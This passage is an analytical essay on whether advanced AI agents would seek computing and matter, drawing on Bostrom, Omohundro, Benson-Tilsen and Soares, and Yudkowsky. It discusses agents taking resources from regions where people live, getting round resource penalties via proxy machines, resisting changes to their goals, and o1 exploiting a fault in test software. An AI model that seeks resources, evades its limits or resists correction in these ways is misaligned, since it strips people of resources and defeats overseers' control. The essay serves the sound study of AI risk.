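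An agent with an unbounded physical goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has to divide its matter between computers and paperclips. Suppose it has M units of matter, uses c of them for computing, and makes f(c) paperclips from each of the others. It maximises f(c) · (M − c). If paperclip technology has a limit, so that f(c) = 1 − e^(−c), and M is 10^30, then the best c is about 69, and almost all the matter becomes paperclips. If extra computing keeps improving the technology, with f(c) = c^0.1, then the agent puts a share 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, of its matter into computers. Neither agent permanently turns the whole Earth into a computer. An agent with an unbounded goal can therefore use less computing than one with a very modest goal, which has no use for matter except to check its work.

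*Prediction* avoids this by having the AI compute first, then take its computers apart and make squiggles from the material. The AI still loses the energy its computers use, and while it computes, the expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach.

### A theorem about taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expressed part of the argument mathematically. They divided a universe into regions and gave an agent a goal that doesn't depend on what happens in one of them, which we can think of as the region where people live. Extracting resources there may use some resources at first, as building solar panels does, but it yields more than it uses.

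They proved that if such an extraction plan fits with an optimal strategy for the rest of the universe, then some optimal strategy takes resources from the region, so the agent's indifference does not protect the people who live there. If the resources also let the agent achieve strictly more elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes them. They also proved that an agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

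They illustrated this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as those regions have enough 0s left, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

The theorems are about matter and energy in general, and we can learn rather little from them about computing. Their agent finds the best strategy without any effort, so it never needs a computer to think with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of agents with limited abilities might reveal an incentive to acquire computing power. So for computing used to make decisions, we still have only the informal argument and whatever we assume about V.

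### Goals with an end

Giving an AI a goal it can finish may not limit how much computing it wants. In Bostrom's paperclip example, an agent that maximises the probability of having reached an exact stopping point does not stop there, because it can use more computing to check that it has succeeded. Payroll and checkers did reach a point where more computing added nothing, but the people who ran those programs had other uses for their time, and nobody has felt a need to use vastly more computing to check the checkers proof.

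An agent may also be unable to tell in advance when, or whether, it will reach its goal. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, might be true but have no proof from the usual axioms, and a search for one would then never finish. After a long search without success, another tenfold increase in computing might have only a tiny chance of helping, but an agent with nothing else to do would still take the extra computing.

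Designers could instead ask for an outcome that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956 that an agent might accept any plan that passes some threshold, which he called satisficing. An agent content with a 99 per cent chance of having 32 paperclips wouldn't need to run any more tests. Benson-Tilsen and Soares object that building a powerful agent that maximises is a "surefire way to satisfice", since its results would certainly pass the threshold. But this shows only that the agent might build one. If it searches small plans first and takes the first adequate one, it will probably make the paperclips and stop. If it chooses at random among all the adequate plans, we have much more reason to worry.

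Another approach is to put the price into the goal. The LessWrong Wiki lists an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible as an exception to the usual drives. In the model above, a penalty of 0.001 for each unit of computing has the same effect as a price of 0.001, so the bounded agent stops at 6.9 units even if matter is free. Counting the units is hard, though. Omohundro suggested in his talk that a system averse to altering its own code might build proxy agents to do it instead. Similarly, a system penalized for its own computing could get the work done on machines the penalty doesn't cover.

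### The cost of getting more

The price p includes whatever it takes to get the resources. For today's AI systems, this could be high, because people own the computers, notice when they are missing, and can switch off a system that takes them.

Bostrom argues that better technology would radically reduce the resources needed for expansion. He imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. A single successful probe would be enough for an agent to start colonising much of the observable universe. Expansion would be worthwhile even if the agent cared only about a small volume of space around its home planet, because it could use resources from elsewhere to defend that volume and compute better ways of arranging it. He adds that agents without such technology may well find expansion not worthwhile, and that competition with equally powerful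 agents complicates the argument in ways nobody yet fully understands.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the same test to the Earth. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would leave people alone because there is more energy in space has to show that the Earth's resources are not also worth taking. They doubt that anyone can show this, since a square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules of chemical energy in living things. On these figures, burning every living thing would yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so the land would be worth more over time. In their model, the agent might trade with people, but only for as long as trade brought in more resources than force would.

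Delay is a disadvantage to an agent that cares more about the near future than about the distant future. Bostrom argues that this would not stop the agent from expanding. If it discounts the resources it will get in a hundred million years, it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe then by roughly the same factor. But discounting does count against thinking for millions of years before acting, because that delays the whole benefit. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a plan that takes effect a thousand years later has to be about 5 × 10^21 times as good. *Prediction*'s author replied that turning the visible universe into squiggles is so much better than turning the Earth into squiggles that a long wait could still be worthwhile. I doubt that this works at such a rate, because the same discounting makes distant matter nearly worthless, and even Andromeda, the nearest large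 galaxy, is 2.5 million light-years away.

### Changing what the agent wants

Noah Smith hoped an AI would make itself content by rewriting its own preferences, but an AI that judged the change by its current goal would have a reason to refuse. Omohundro thought his chess robot would resist even a change that made it care about checkers as well.

Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to the claim that an agent will try to keep its goals. A very poor system might adopt a marketer's goals in return for payment, and a defeated one might agree to a change that preserved part of what it wanted. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to make its promises credible, or drop some part of them that took a lot of resources to store and rarely mattered. None of these exceptions gives an agent a general reason to want less computing. But an agent in a world with other powerful agents could promise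 to limit its computing as part of a bargain, and change its own goals to make that promise credible.

Smith's proposal looked most promising for an AI that wants a feeling of satisfaction, and Omohundro describes a similar case. If the chess robot wants the register that counts its wins to hold as large a number as possible, it can increase the number without playing. It might then lose interest in chess but still want more computing, to make the register bigger or to protect it better.

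### A little sunlight

Some people accept that a superintelligence would want a great deal but hope it would leave a little for us. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite, argued in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Yudkowsky (2024) argues against a later version of this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

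Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with a shell that captures its energy. Leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would lose them about 4.5 × 10^−10 of that energy. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury-goods company, is $77. Whether Arnault would send you $77 depends on whether he wants to, and has very little to do with the size of his fortune. Yudkowsky also doesn't think we could buy the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain by trading even when one of them is better at producing everything, but it doesn't say that what a people can produce is worth more than the land they live on. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered anyway.

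The argument assumes that at least some superintelligences would want all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons for this, one of them commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard that as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks that training for this produces systems that don't give up easily. He cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test software, started the computer itself and made it output the answer.

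This is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but weaker evidence of a tendency to seek resources, since o1 took only what it needed for the answer. Commercial pressure also discourages heavy use of computing, because the company pays for it and can train its systems to use less.

His other reason is that he expects training to produce a complicated goal with many parts. He thinks limits on space, time and effort would have to be added to such a goal, and that a simple training process won't usually add them. Some part of the goal would then probably let the AI "always do a little better by expending one more erg of energy" (an erg is a very small unit of energy). He also thinks that a lazy AI might build one that isn't lazy. In terms of the model, he expects V to keep rising and p to be very low.

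Under the same assumptions, an agent would lose very little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. If V = ln c, giving up a fraction 4.5 × 10^−10 of its computing would lower V by 4.5 × 10^−10, while doubling its computing would raise V by 0.69. An agent that cared about people even a billionth as much as it cared about one more doubling would let that sunlight through. A bounded agent with plenty of computing would lose even less value. Yudkowsky would probably agree with the arithmetic, since his point is that abundance can't replace caring. He notes that 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would be enough to run every human body.

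The disagreement is therefore about whether a superintelligence would care about us at all. Yudkowsky remarks that Arnault could not spend $77 on each of three billion things, and that there are far more possible things than that to care about. But an AI trained on human writing seems more likely to care slightly about people than about some random thing. Slight concern might not be enough, though. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, an agent that cares about a region still rearranges it to suit its own preferences, and burns whatever is left over.
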